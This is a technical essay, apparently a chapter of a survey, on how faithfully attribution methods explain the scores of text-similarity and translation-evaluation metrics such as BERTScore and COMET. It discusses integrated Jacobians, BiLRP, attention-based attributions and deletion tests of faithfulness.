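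Two optional BERTScore settings complicate the display slightly. The first gives rare tokens more weight, using minus the logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain the token. A token found in one reference out of a thousand then counts about ten times as much as a token found in half of them, so a display without the weights could be misleading. The second rescales the score with a baseline b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, by computing (score − b) / (1 − b). With a baseline of 0.70, for example, a recall of 0.738 becomes 0.13, and a grid of raw cosines would make the match look much better than the rescaled score does. Both problems are easy to fix by showing the weights and rescaling the cells.

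### What a cell contains

The cell labels are a harder problem because the language model repeatedly updates each token's embedding with information from the other tokens. The cell for "cars" and "imports" may reach 0.60 partly because "foreign" is next to "cars".

Changing one word, so that the reference reads "people like toy cars", also changes the embeddings of the other three words, so their rows can move too, although the labels suggest that only the changed word's row should. Suppose the changed word's best match falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and the others fall from 0.80 to 0.78, from 0.85 to 0.84 and from 0.60 to 0.50. The changed word's row alone would lower recall by 0.075, to 0.663, but all four changes together lower it to 0.630. Almost a third of the drop comes from the rows for unchanged words. The display's arithmetic is still correct, because the new score is exactly the average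 of the new best matches. The display is wrong only if a reader takes each row as the contribution of the word beside it.

How much the other cells change depends on the sentence, the language model and the layer from which BERTScore takes its embeddings. Anyone can measure this by running the metric before and after editing the sentence.

Zhang and colleagues chose contextual embeddings deliberately, so that the metric would detect when a translation swaps cause and effect, writing "B because A" for "A because B". If each word had a fixed embedding, every word in "she left because he shouted" would have a perfect match in "he shouted because she left", and the score would be 1. With contextual embeddings, the matches between identical words can fall below 1, which lowers the score. The error is in the word order, but no cell in the display represents word order, so it can appear only as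 slightly weak matches, such as "left" with "left".

In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a survey of ways to explain similarity scores, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out that aligned token embeddings are not aligned input tokens. They warn that inspecting such an alignment can deceive the reader. The green highlights in MISEM's toolbox have the same limitation, since they are also based on comparing contextual embeddings.

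Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, tested a word-matching display on a task where the right answer was known. They trained a model based on BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share. The model learned the task well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between its scores and the true counts on new sentences. A faithful explanation should therefore mark mainly pairs of identical nouns. The display, a grid of token similarities, instead marked identical words of every kind, including those the model had learned to leave out of its count. The grid's average agreement with the true pairs, measured as a cosine, was 0.67, compared with 0.81 for an attribution method called BiLRP.

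This is only indirect evidence about BERTScore. The noun-counting model uses learned weights to combine its token embeddings into one embedding per sentence, so it doesn't use the grid in its calculation, and the weights could cancel a match that looks strong. The true pairs are also what the model was supposed to use, but its counts were sometimes wrong, and in those cases it must have used something else.

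### Why a similarity score needs pairs of words

Attribution methods are meant to trace the score back through the language model to earlier values, ideally to the words. Most were designed for models with one input, such as a classifier that labels a review as positive, and they give each word a single number.

Giving each word a single number is awkward for similarity. In many models the score is the dot product of two embeddings, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A product has no natural split between its factors. It makes little sense to ask how much of the 12 in 3 × 4 = 12 is due to the 3. Similarly, "coffee" in one sentence raises the score only if something in the other sentence matches it. A single number for "coffee" can show that it mattered, but not whether it matched "espresso" or merely "drink".

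Pair attributions fill a grid that looks like BERTScore's, but each cell is instead supposed to hold the pair's contribution to the score, which can be negative.

### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó derived one such method in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023). A Siamese encoder uses the same model to turn each of two texts into an embedding, then compares the embeddings. Sentence-BERT, the model inside MISEM, is an example.

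The method needs a neutral input, a stand-in for a text with no content. Möller and colleagues use a row of padding tokens, the filler that models add to short texts, as long as the real text. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Move from the neutral input to the first text in N equal steps, changing all the numbers that represent the tokens a little at a time.
2. At each step, compute how strongly every entry of the sentence embedding responds to every input number. The table of these responses is called a Jacobian.
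3. Average the tables over all the steps. The result is the integrated Jacobian.
4. Do the same for the second text.
5. Combine the two into a value for every pair of input numbers, then add up the values that belong to the same pair of tokens.

Call the texts a and b, the neutral input r and the integrated Jacobians Jᵃ and Jᵇ. The value for input number i of the first text and input number j of the second is

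A(i,j) = (aᵢ − rᵢ) × Σₖ Jᵃ(k,i) Jᵇ(k,j) × (bⱼ − rⱼ)

where k runs over the entries of the sentence embedding.

The values add up to the score if the neutral input r has an embedding of zero. The integrated Jacobian along the path from r to a then divides the whole embedding of a among the input numbers, and the same holds for b. The score is the dot product of the two embeddings, so multiplying out the two sums gives a sum over all pairs of input numbers, one from a and one from b.

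Padding does not have an embedding of zero, so Möller and colleagues subtract its embedding from every other embedding. They also replace the cosine, which is undefined for a zero embedding, with a dot product, and then retrain the model. They describe the loss in performance as modest because their best model's correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.876 to 0.859. Those figures use the cosine, but the attributions add up to the dot product, which reaches only 0.826 in the adjusted model. For a RoBERTa-based model not previously trained on sentence similarity, the correlation fell from 0.861 to 0.777 even with the cosine. The exact method therefore explains a somewhat different and usually worse model than the one a developer started with.

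Without the adjustment, the values add up to

f(a,b) − f(a,r) − f(r,b) + f(r,r)

where f is the score of two inputs. This is close to f(a,b) only if the other terms are small or happen to cancel. With cosine similarity and the same neutral input on both sides, f(r,r) is 1. If two texts score 0.8 with each other and 0.3 with the neutral input, the total is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.2. Opitz and colleagues report that approximate attributions for unmodified models correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. That speaks for the pattern in the grid, but says nothing about its total.

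Averaging over a limited number of steps adds a small error, which can be measured as the gap between the total and the score. Möller and colleagues found a gap of about 0.005 in their best model when they traced the score back to the ninth layer with 50 steps. Tracing it to the seventh layer took 1,000 steps to reach a gap of 0.002. For earlier layers, the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 steps, the most they could run. In a RoBERTa-based model of the same depth, they traced the score all the way to the input with an error of about 0.01.

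So for their best model, the accurate attributions stop at a layer where the tokens have already exchanged information. A cell that pairs "coffee" with "coffee" therefore describes the embeddings at those two positions, which also contain information from other tokens. BERTScore's display has the same problem, though tokens have exchanged less information at earlier layers.

### What the total can establish

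Möller and colleagues argue that because the attributions add up to the score, they "*faithfully* explain which aspects of the inputs the model regards as important". An exact total does mean that no part of the score is missing from the display. If a score is 0.82 and the cells add up to 0.50, the display leaves out whatever accounts for the other 0.32. But even with an exact total, the shares can be in the wrong cells. Putting the entire 0.82 into the cell that pairs the first words of the two texts would also give an exact total.

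How integrated Jacobians distribute the score depends on the neutral input, though it isn't arbitrary. Suppose a toy encoder represents each word by one number and multiplies the numbers in a text. If one text has two words with values 2 and 3, and the other has one word with value 1, the score is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6.

If the neutral version of the two-word text is (0, 0), the method gives each word 3. If the neutral version is (2, 0), the first word never changes along the path, so it gets 0 and the second word gets 6. With (0, 3), the first word gets all 6. All three neutral inputs have an embedding of zero, and all three grids add up to 6. Setting either word to zero would remove the whole 6, but none of the grids gives 6 to both words. Negation may well behave like this, since "not" does little without a word to negate.

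The grid also depends on which layer the score is traced to. When Möller and colleagues traced the scores of their best model to layer 11, 38% of the cells were negative. When they traced the scores to the output layer, 95% were positive. In one of their examples, "poorly" counts against the similarity of two sentences at layers 7 and 11, but not at the output layer. All of these grids add up to the same score, apart from the small numerical error, but each divides it among the embeddings at a different stage. A user who sees only one grid will probably assume it shows what the words themselves contribute.

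At the output layer, the method can turn back into a word-matching display. Many models average their token embeddings to form the sentence embedding, which makes every Jacobian the same constant. Each cell is then the dot product of two token embeddings, after subtracting the neutral embeddings, divided by the number of token pairs.

The guarantee also fails when a display shows only the strongest pairs. The strongest 5% of cells added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because large positive and negative cells cancel. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the cells to get the standard deviation below 5 points.

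BiLRP provides further evidence that different grids can have the same total. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*. It passes the score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it at each layer according to what each part contributed. A setting called γ gives extra weight to positive connections. They proved that for one class of networks the cells add up to the score whatever the value of γ, so the total can't be used to choose γ. They then trained a network to count matching digits in two sequences of six, which it learned almost perfectly. The grid agreed best with the true matches when γ was slightly above zero, and it had spurious negative cells when γ was zero.

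Vasileiou and Eberle do regard the total as useful. They modified BiLRP for newer language models so that the cells add up more closely to the score, and they credit this for part of its success at finding shared nouns. A related method whose cells add up less closely scored only 0.62 for agreement with the true pairs, below the plain word-matching grid. A total far from the score may therefore be a good reason to distrust a grid, although a close match is only weak evidence that the grid is right.

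Integrated Jacobian grids also face a theoretical objection. Summing each row of an exact grid gives the number that integrated gradients, the older one-input method, would assign to that row's word in the first text, with the second text held fixed. Integrated gradients is one of the methods whose attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline, such as a neutral input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for flexible models like neural networks, such attributions can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to a small change in the input.

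For example, suppose the score climbs from 0 to 6 during the first half of the path from the neutral input to the text, then stays flat. The attributions still add up to 6, although small changes to the text itself have no effect on the score. The proof concerns what a user can infer without further assumptions about the model, so it does not show that the attributions are wrong for any particular metric. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead.

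Möller has since become more cautious. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024), Möller (spelled Moeller there), Tilli and colleagues cite the theorem and write that their attributions are not "guaranteed robust and faithful explanations". Opitz and colleagues, including Möller, extend the warning to every method in their survey and suggest treating each as a separate piece of evidence.

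### Checking attributions against changed inputs

The later work includes tests that are needed even when attributions add up exactly to the score. CLIP models score how well a caption fits an image by comparing one embedding of each. Moeller and colleagues removed parts of the image in order of their attributions and recorded how fast the score fell. The area under the resulting curve is smaller when a method finds the important parts sooner. For one model, the area was 65.9 with integrated Jacobians and 85.0 when parts were removed at random. Multiplying the final embeddings of words and image parts, which is the nearest equivalent of a word-matching display, gave 101.4, a worse result than random removal.

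Multiplying the embeddings worked better for words than for images. When Moeller and colleagues removed words from the caption, the areas were 4.3 for integrated Jacobians, 6.3 for the multiplied embeddings and 7.5 for random removal. CLIP doesn't calculate its score from a grid of multiplied embeddings, so the poor result for images should not be extended to BERTScore. Removing pieces of a caption or image also produces strange inputs that may never have been in the model's training data.

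To avoid strange inputs, Moeller and colleagues also replaced one object in a caption with a different but reasonable one. This should lower both the score and the attribution linking the changed words to the original object in the image. In a small set of image-caption pairs that they checked by hand, each fell in 95.2% of cases. With automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1% of cases, but the attribution supposed to explain it fell in only 74.1%.

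*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of test into the explanation itself. The method hides many combinations of words and image parts, records the score each time, and finds the values for single pieces and pairs that best predict these scores. Both parts of a pair can also come from the same input, such as "not" and "good" in one caption. An explanation is then faithful if its average error over many altered inputs is small, whereas integrated Jacobians have to match only one score.

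The toy example shows the difference. There are eight ways to keep or remove its three words, and the score is 6 with all three and 0 otherwise. If all eight count equally, the best explanation in Baniecki and colleagues' sense predicts 5.25 for the complete texts, so it doesn't add up to the score, but it is never wrong by more than 0.75. The grid with two shares of 3 is exactly right for the complete texts, but it predicts 3 instead of 0 when either word of the two-word text is missing. Users of Baniecki and colleagues' method must still decide how much weight to give to heavily altered inputs. The method also takes a lot of computation, because an image with 196 parts and a caption with 30 tokens together have 25,425 pairs.

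Integrated Jacobians remain in use. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies them to CLIP to predict where people look. Good predictions would show that the attributions are plausible, not that they are faithful. *Xetrieval* (2026) instead explains search results using embedding features described in ordinary language, so its explanations do not depend on assigning meaning to single tokens.

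A small extension of the BERTScore display would help. Each cell is a dot product of two token embeddings, so a pair attribution method could divide its value among all the words of both sentences. A simpler tool could let the user replace a word and mark every cell whose value changes. In the cars example, the user could then see how much the match between "cars" and "imports" depends on "foreign".

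## Token attributions judged by their agreement with human-marked errors

Metrics trained on human ratings, such as COMET, do not calculate the score by averaging word matches, so a developer who wants to know which words lowered a score must compute attributions separately. The usual methods give each word of the translation one number, and researchers have mostly judged these attributions by whether the high numbers fall on the words that people marked as errors.

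### How the methods assign numbers to words

- Gradient norm measures how strongly the score responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a token. It records the size of the response but not whether the score goes up or down.
- Attention uses weights inside the language model. Every layer has several attention heads, and each head sets how much every token draws on the others. Averaging a head's weights gives one number per token.
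- Attention times gradient multiplies a head's weights by the size of the score's response to that head's value vectors, which carry information between tokens. *CometKiwi* (2022) applied this version to translation metrics.
- Embedding alignment finds the best cosine match for each translation token in the reference, the source or both, as BERTScore does. A poor match counts as a sign of an error.
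- LIME hides random words many times, reruns the metric, and fits a linear formula that predicts the score from the words still present. Each word's coefficient is its attribution.
- SHAP also hides words, and averages what a word adds to the score over all combinations of the other words.

Suppose a two-word translation scores 0.9. Without its first word it scores 0.3, without its second 0.5, and without either 0.2. Leave-one-out, the simplest method of this kind, gives the first word 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the second 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. SHAP averages these values with what each word adds on its own. The first word adds 0.3 alone and 0.6 beside the second, so it gets 0.45. The second adds 0.1 alone and 0.4 beside the first, so it gets 0.25. The two SHAP values sum to 0.7, the difference between the full score and the score without either word.

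Computing exact SHAP values requires scoring a sentence with every possible combination of its words hidden, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra word. *BMX* (Leiter, Nguyen and Eger, 2022) therefore computed them only for sentences of up to seven tokens. It replaced hidden words with the string "UNKWORDZ", so the metric scored very unnatural text.

The methods also differ in what a high number means. LIME and SHAP give high numbers to words that raise the score, so researchers reverse the sign when they look for errors. Attention and gradient norm don't show whether a word raises or lowers the score. Researchers assume that the words with the highest numbers are errors, although in a good translation the metric may respond most to correct words.

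### How agreement with people became the test

People who rate a translation look for its errors. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) hypothesised in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* that successful metrics also detect errors. If so, attributions for the overall score should identify the incorrectly translated words, and developers could find errors without paying bilingual experts to mark training data. The paper proposed comparing attributions with human marks as a test of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

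Their marks came from post-editing, in which a professional corrects the translation and every changed word counts as an error. This can mark far too many words. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn et al., 2021) gives the example "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The corrected version has a different word order, so the automatic comparison labelled every word an error. For the shared task, a competition on common data, annotators rated each translation and highlighted the words that explained their rating. In this sentence, most annotators highlighted only "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal".

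The task covered four language pairs, and six teams submitted a score for every translation and every word. The annotators agreed only moderately about which words of a translation were wrong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 to 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

Two measures of agreement between attributions and human marks have become standard. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error word has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen correct word from the same translation. Random numbers give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Recall@K looks at the K words with the highest attributions, where K is the number of words that people marked. If r of those K words are marked errors, then

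Recall@K = r / K

Suppose a ten-word translation has two marked errors, and an attribution method ranks them first and fourth. Pairing each error with each of the eight correct words gives 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. The first-ranked error outranks all eight correct words and the fourth-ranked error outranks six, so the AUC is 14/16 = 0.875. Only one of the two errors is among the top two words, so Recall@K is 0.5.

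Researchers compute both measures for each translation and average the results. They exclude translations with no marked errors, because the measures are undefined for them. Neither formula includes the metric's score, so an attribution map can get a perfect result on both whatever the score was.

In the 2021 results, accurate scores often did not come with accurate attributions. For German to Chinese, the submission whose scores correlated best with human ratings (0.50) had an AUC of 0.63 for words of the translation. The submission with the best AUC (0.85) had a correlation of only 0.29. It came from NICT-Kyoto, the overall winner, which had trained its model on artificial word-level labels, so the model had learned to mark errors directly as well as to predict scores.

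WMT took over the task in 2022 and banned training on word-level labels of any kind. In *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, Zerva, Blain and colleagues (2022) reason that an explanation extracted from a reasonably good quality estimation system should indicate the errors. They ranked teams by Recall@K alone and ignored the quality of the sentence scores. Since nobody can highlight a missing word, they labeled the word after the gap as the error, even if that word was correct. A metric could therefore rightly lower its score for the omission without responding to the labeled word.

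### The results for COMET and UniTE

In *The Inside Story*, Rei and colleagues extended the test to metrics that read a reference. They compared COMET and UniTE, which are both built on the language model XLM-R. COMET encodes each text separately, whereas UniTE encodes them together, so its attention can link words in the translation to words in the reference. They trained UniTE on COMET's training data to keep the comparison fair. The human marks were MQM error spans in about 47,000 translations of news and TED talks, from English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English.

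These are the averages over the three language pairs, with UniTE reading both source and reference:

| Attribution method | COMET, AUC | COMET, Recall@K | UniTE, AUC | UniTE, Recall@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the reference | 0.679 | 0.352 | – | – |
| Alignment with source and reference | 0.669 | 0.350 | 0.646 | 0.309 |
| Gradient norm | 0.582 | 0.250 | 0.606 | 0.257 |
| Attention | 0.608 | 0.268 | 0.659 | 0.342 |
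| Attention times gradient | 0.669 | 0.295 | 0.693 | 0.351 |

With the best attribution method for COMET, a marked word outranks an unmarked one about 68% of the time, and on average roughly a third of the marked words appear in the top K. Rei and colleagues conclude that the metrics "leverage token-level information that can be directly attributed to translation errors".

They also argue that the best method depends on the metric's design. In their view, alignment suits COMET because COMET encodes the texts separately, and attention suits UniTE because its attention connects them. For COMET, the AUC figures only weakly support this. Attention times gradient did better than alignment for German (0.710 against 0.694) and Russian (0.662 against 0.647), and alignment had the higher average because of Chinese to English. But on Recall@K, alignment did better for all three pairs.

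Most errors in these translations were not serious, so Rei and colleagues also planted critical errors in 2,610 correct Chinese-to-English translations (their breakdown by type adds up to 2,609). They changed names in 978 translations and numbers in 432, negated or reversed the meaning of 669, and added invented content to 530. Recall@K was up to nearly 30% higher than for ordinary errors. Invented content was the easiest to find. COMET's attributions did worse than UniTE's on names, numbers and negation.

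The advantage for invented content may be partly due to its length. In one example, the inserted passages make up about half of a 26-word sentence, so random attributions would have an expected Recall@K of about 0.5. In another, "Russia" replaces "Vietnam" in an 11-word sentence, so the expected Recall@K would be 0.09. Rei and colleagues give no chance levels for the different types of error. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between COMET and UniTE, because both received the same translations.

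### How researchers choose attention heads

The version of XLM-R in both metrics has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so attention alone yields 384 maps of each translation. Rei and colleagues averaged the maps of the "top 5 heads". They don't state how they ranked the heads or on what data, but they cite two earlier papers for the practice, both of which used human error labels.

In *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021) computed the AUC of every head on Romanian-to-English validation data. The AUCs ranged from about 0.39, which is worse than chance, to 0.79. *CometKiwi* also describes using development data to look for the best-performing heads. The 2022 rules allowed this because nobody trained the metric on the labels.

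The search finds heads that respond to errors in new translations. The 2021 team's final submission, which averaged maps from several models, reached an AUC of 0.88 on the official Romanian-to-English test set. But the search selects heads by how well they match the errors people marked, not by how much they affect the score. It would keep a head that tracks errors closely even if later layers make little use of it, and discard one that strongly affects the score but attends to sentence length or punctuation.

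If Rei and colleagues followed the earlier practice, the attention results in their table used human labels that gradient norm did not need. UniTE's 0.693 would then show that some of its heads can locate errors, but not that these heads are typical of what drives its score.

### From agreement to use

The argument from human agreement runs as follows:

1. The metric's scores agree with human scores.
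2. Its attributions fall on the words that people marked as errors.
3. So the metric uses those errors to compute its scores.

The first premise is only partly true. On the data that Rei and colleagues used, COMET's correlation with human ratings of individual translations ranged from 0.297 to 0.445. Even at 0.445, the ratings account for only about a fifth of the variation in the scores. Some of the rest is noise in the ratings, but much of it could come from things other than errors. A metric can also agree with people to a similar degree without using the source, as sentinel-cand does.

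The second premise is true on average, and with so many translations, the gap between 0.679 and 0.5 is far too large to be due to chance. But most marked words are not in the top K.

Even if both premises held perfectly, the conclusion would follow only if the attributions also showed what the score depends on. This property is faithfulness, which the agreement was supposed to help establish.

Embedding alignment makes the gap easy to see. It compares token embeddings and stops there, without consulting the layers that turn the embeddings into a score. Suppose someone replaced COMET's final network with one that returns 0.5 for every translation. The score would no longer depend on errors or anything else. The alignment map would stay exactly the same, and so would its AUC of 0.679. Plain attention would also stay the same. Gradient norm and attention times gradient would both fall to zero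 everywhere, because a constant score has no response to measure. (Replacing layers with random ones is also a general test of explanations.)

Rei and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, listing as a limitation that they did not explore how COMET combines its sentence embeddings into a score. They also cite earlier evidence that gradient-based explanations can be faithful, but that evidence comes from other models. Leiter and colleagues found in their survey that nobody had specifically tested any of these attribution methods for faithfulness on translation metrics.

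Gradient norm takes the whole computation into account, yet it agreed with people least. Ranking methods by human agreement can therefore favour one that ignores the final layers over one that includes them. Gradient norm isn't necessarily the most faithful method, though, because a score can depend heavily on a word and still barely respond to a tiny change in it.

Better evidence supports the reverse inference, that when a model uses the errors, its attributions agree with the human marks. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras inserted easy errors into half of a set of human translations and trained a model to tell the damaged translations from the intact ones. The model reached an F1 of 0.97, which it could hardly have done without using the errors, and the attributions in its later layers were highest on them. So attributions can identify errors when a model uses them. Inferring use from agreement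 requires showing that attributions do not identify errors when the model doesn't use them, and that needs a control.

### Maps that find errors without explaining the score

Rei and colleagues report such a control in an appendix, where they repeated the alignment test with XLM-R before any training on human ratings. This model produces no quality score, so its attribution map cannot explain one. When aligned with the reference, it reached an AUC of 0.664 and a Recall@K of 0.331, compared with 0.679 and 0.352 for COMET.

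They interpret the difference as a sign that training aligned the embeddings better with errors. That may be right, but the improvement is small. COMET's AUC is 0.179 above chance and the untrained model's is 0.164 above, so more than nine tenths of the above-chance agreement was present before the model was trained to score.

Rei and colleagues also suggest that COMET may sometimes largely ignore the source. That may well be true, but the same control shows that their evidence for it is poor. They point out that COMET's alignment map agrees better with human-marked errors when it uses the reference (0.679) than when it uses the source (0.614). XLM-R shows nearly the same gap (0.664 against 0.610) without any training on ratings, probably because matching words within one language is easier than matching them across two.

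A submission to the 2021 shared task gives similar evidence. In *Reference-Free Word- and Sentence-Level Translation Evaluation with Token-Matching Metrics*, Leiter (2021) aligned the source and the translation using three versions of XLM-R, none of them trained on translation ratings. For words of the translation, the AUC was 0.87 for Romanian to English, compared with 0.88 for the best attention-based entry without word-level training. Leiter's metric was ahead of that entry for Estonian to English, 0.84 to 0.82, but well behind it for German to Chinese. Its score is computed from the best matches, so the attribution map accurately reflects the calculation. The same kind of map has no such connection to COMET's score, and agreement with human-marked errors cannot distinguish the two cases.

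Even a different program can produce a map that agrees with people. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras compared their attributions with the probabilities that the translation system had assigned to its own words, treating improbable words as likely errors. The metric never sees these probabilities. The table shows the AUC for translations into English that contain at least one error:

| Source of the word-level numbers | Romanian | Estonian | Nepali |
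|---|---|---|---|
| The metric's attention | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients for the metric | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| LIME for the metric | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| The translation system's own probabilities | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| A model trained to mark wrong words | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The translation system's uncertainty matches the human marks about as well as the metric's attributions do. This may be because errors tend to occur at difficult words, and many different calculations respond to difficulty. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras found that the highest attributions went to rare words in translations the metric rated poorly, and to common words in translations it rated highly. A metric that penalised rare words, whether or not they were correct, could therefore produce attributions that match the human marks better than chance.

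Agreement with human-marked errors also depends heavily on the attribution method. Treviso and colleagues applied several methods to one metric and one set of Romanian-to-English translations, so the scores and what produced them stayed the same. For words of the translation, AUC was 0.81 for attention scaled by the size of the value vectors, 0.66 for integrated gradients, and 0.59 for both LIME and leave-one-out. Attention had an advantage because its figure comes from a head that did well on the same data. Even so, someone who had tried only LIME would have concluded that the metric made little use of errors.

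Leave-one-out agreed poorly with the human-marked errors, although it directly measures how the score changes when a word is removed. The score may still have depended on those errors. Removing a wrong word doesn't supply the right one, so the score may stay low. For example, "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert" is still ungrammatical without the wrong verb, "bekamen".

### A weak metric or a weak explanation

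A faithful map can also agree poorly with human-marked errors. Suppose the reference is "the bridge is open", the translation is "the bridge is not open", and the metric ignores negation, giving 0.9 with or without "not". A faithful map gives "not" an attribution of zero. The human annotator marks only that word, so the map's Recall@K is 0. In an alignment map, "not" would probably have the worst match in the reference, giving a Recall@K of 1 even though the word made no difference to the score.

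COMET's low recall on names, numbers and negation therefore has two possible explanations. The metric may not penalise these errors, in which case the map correctly shows a weakness, or the score may fall as it should while the map fails to highlight the words responsible. Rei and colleagues favour the first explanation and suspect that encoding the sentences separately gives different numbers similar embeddings. However, COMET's later layers receive the differences between sentence embeddings and could amplify a small one.

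The planted errors make the diagnosis easy to test. Every damaged translation has an intact original, so running COMET on both would show how far the score falls for each type of error. Rei and colleagues report the recall of the attributions but not these drops in score. The diagnosis is probably right, given what other researchers had found, but the attributions alone could not establish it.

A similar problem arises with ordinary errors. In one German translation, the expert marked only one major error, the verb "griffen", but COMET's strongest highlights were on other words. COMET gave the translation a low score of 0.68, compared with its English to German average of 0.856. Rei and colleagues describe the low score as faithful to the highlights, even though the assessment disagrees with the expert. No pattern of highlights could show that the attributions are wrong if highlights on errors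 count as evidence that the metric uses errors and highlights elsewhere count as evidence that the metric is mistaken.

### When finding the errors is enough

Users who only want to find errors can do without faithfulness, as Leiter and colleagues argue. Agreement with expert marks measures what these users need, and an alignment map that finds errors is useful to them even if it is unrelated to the score.

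This is a good defence of the shared tasks, but not of using the same results to diagnose a metric or check it for social bias. Alignment would be a particularly bad guide for a developer who suspected a metric was biased after seeing women's names highlighted, because a name can match poorly without lowering the score.

Non-expert users also need some protection, because a language learner often cannot tell a real error from a false alarm. Leiter and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to test both the scores and the explanations against expert judgments.

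Even users who only want to find errors may be better off with a model trained to mark wrong words, which beat every attribution method in all three languages in the table above. Attributions make most sense where nobody has marked enough errors to train such a model. The 2021 task had no training data for German to Chinese, and there the attention-based entry did about as well as the same team's model trained on word labels from other language pairs. Its AUC was slightly lower (0.68 against 0.71) and its Recall@K slightly higher (0.37 against 0.34).

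WMT has since moved towards asking systems to mark errors directly. Its 2023 quality estimation task added a track for marking error spans and their severity, and teams either prompted GPT-4 or trained models to do this. xCOMET, in the 2025 round, and the programs in WMT's 2026 error-detection task also mark errors. Translators therefore have much less need to extract error marks from a metric trained only to give a score. Agreement with experts is a proper test of whether the marked errors describe the translation accurately, but a metric that outputs both errors and a score may not have derived one from the other.

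## Tests that change the text or the metric

Most tests of faithfulness change the text, run the metric again and check whether the score moves as the explanation implies. Others change the metric and check whether the explanation changes too. Researchers developed nearly all of these tests on text or image classifiers, so the tests need some adjustment for translation metrics.

### Deleting the highlighted words

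The standard deletion measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Both compare the model's output for a full text with its output for a reduced one. For a metric, write s(y) for the score of translation y, and r for the words that the explanation highlights:

comprehensiveness = s(y) − s(y without r)

sufficiency = s(y) − s(r alone)

Suppose "Die Dinge wurden kompliziert" scores 0.81 and the explanation credits "wurden kompliziert". If removing these two words lowers the score to 0.30, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.51. If keeping only these two words lowers the score to 0.70, sufficiency is the drop of 0.11. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the score depends on the credited words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone almost produce the score.

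Attribution methods don't specify how many words to delete, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% and average the results. They also repeat the test with randomly chosen words, because deleting any words damages a text. On movie reviews, deleting random words lowered the model's confidence by 0.058 on average, compared with 0.129 for words chosen by attention and 0.187 for words chosen by LIME.

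Attention agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked in these reviews. Across the seven datasets, attention agreed best with people on five, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. So the two kinds of test can favour different methods, though LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness because its own procedure is similar to that test.

Papers define sufficiency and comprehensiveness differently, so a reported "comprehensiveness of 0.2" can't be interpreted without the formula. In DeYoung and colleagues' version, low sufficiency is good. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead measures how similar the new output is to the old one, which makes high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness good. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) swaps the names of the two measures.

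Different tests of faithfulness can also disagree about the same explanation. In *ferret*, a software library for such tests, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) use the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which a sentiment model rates as 92% likely to be positive. SHAP attributes the prediction to the two uses of "great" and scores well on comprehensiveness (0.41) and sufficiency (0.09). One version of integrated gradients scores 0.00 and 1.00, which looks like complete failure. Yet its ranking of the words agrees better with leave-one-out, a third test in the library, than SHAP's does (0.52 against 0.43).

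The 0.00 occurs because the library discards words with negative attributions before deleting anything, and this method gave all seven tokens negative attributions, leaving nothing to delete. The 1.00 can't come from the formula, because the initial probability was only 0.92.

### When sufficiency rises and comprehensiveness falls

*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard deletion results can be to interpret. The researchers gave two language models texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and asked them to label each text, copy out the words that served as evidence, and explain the label in either the language of the text or English. Comprehensiveness was the share of labels that changed when the researchers masked the evidence. Sufficiency was the share that stayed the same when they masked everything else, so here a higher value is better.

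Asking for the explanation in English lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. For Qwen2.5-7B on a logical inference task with Hindi texts, comprehensiveness fell from 0.719 to 0.461 and sufficiency rose from 0.253 to 0.387. Agreement with human-marked evidence also rose, from 0.417 to 0.467, while accuracy barely changed. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the English explanations cite evidence that would justify the label but is not necessary for the model's prediction.

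That may be right, but two other interpretations also fit the numbers. One is that the text is redundant. If two passages each justify a label, either is sufficient without being necessary, even when the model uses both.

Both measures, when expressed as rates of change, also allow the other reading, that the labels became harder to change whichever words were masked. For the Hindi texts, masking the evidence changed 71.9% of labels and masking everything else changed 74.7%. With English explanations, the rates were 46.1% and 61.3%. Both rates fell in all 24 combinations. Masking the same number of random words under both conditions would help separate this possibility from a change in the quality of the evidence.

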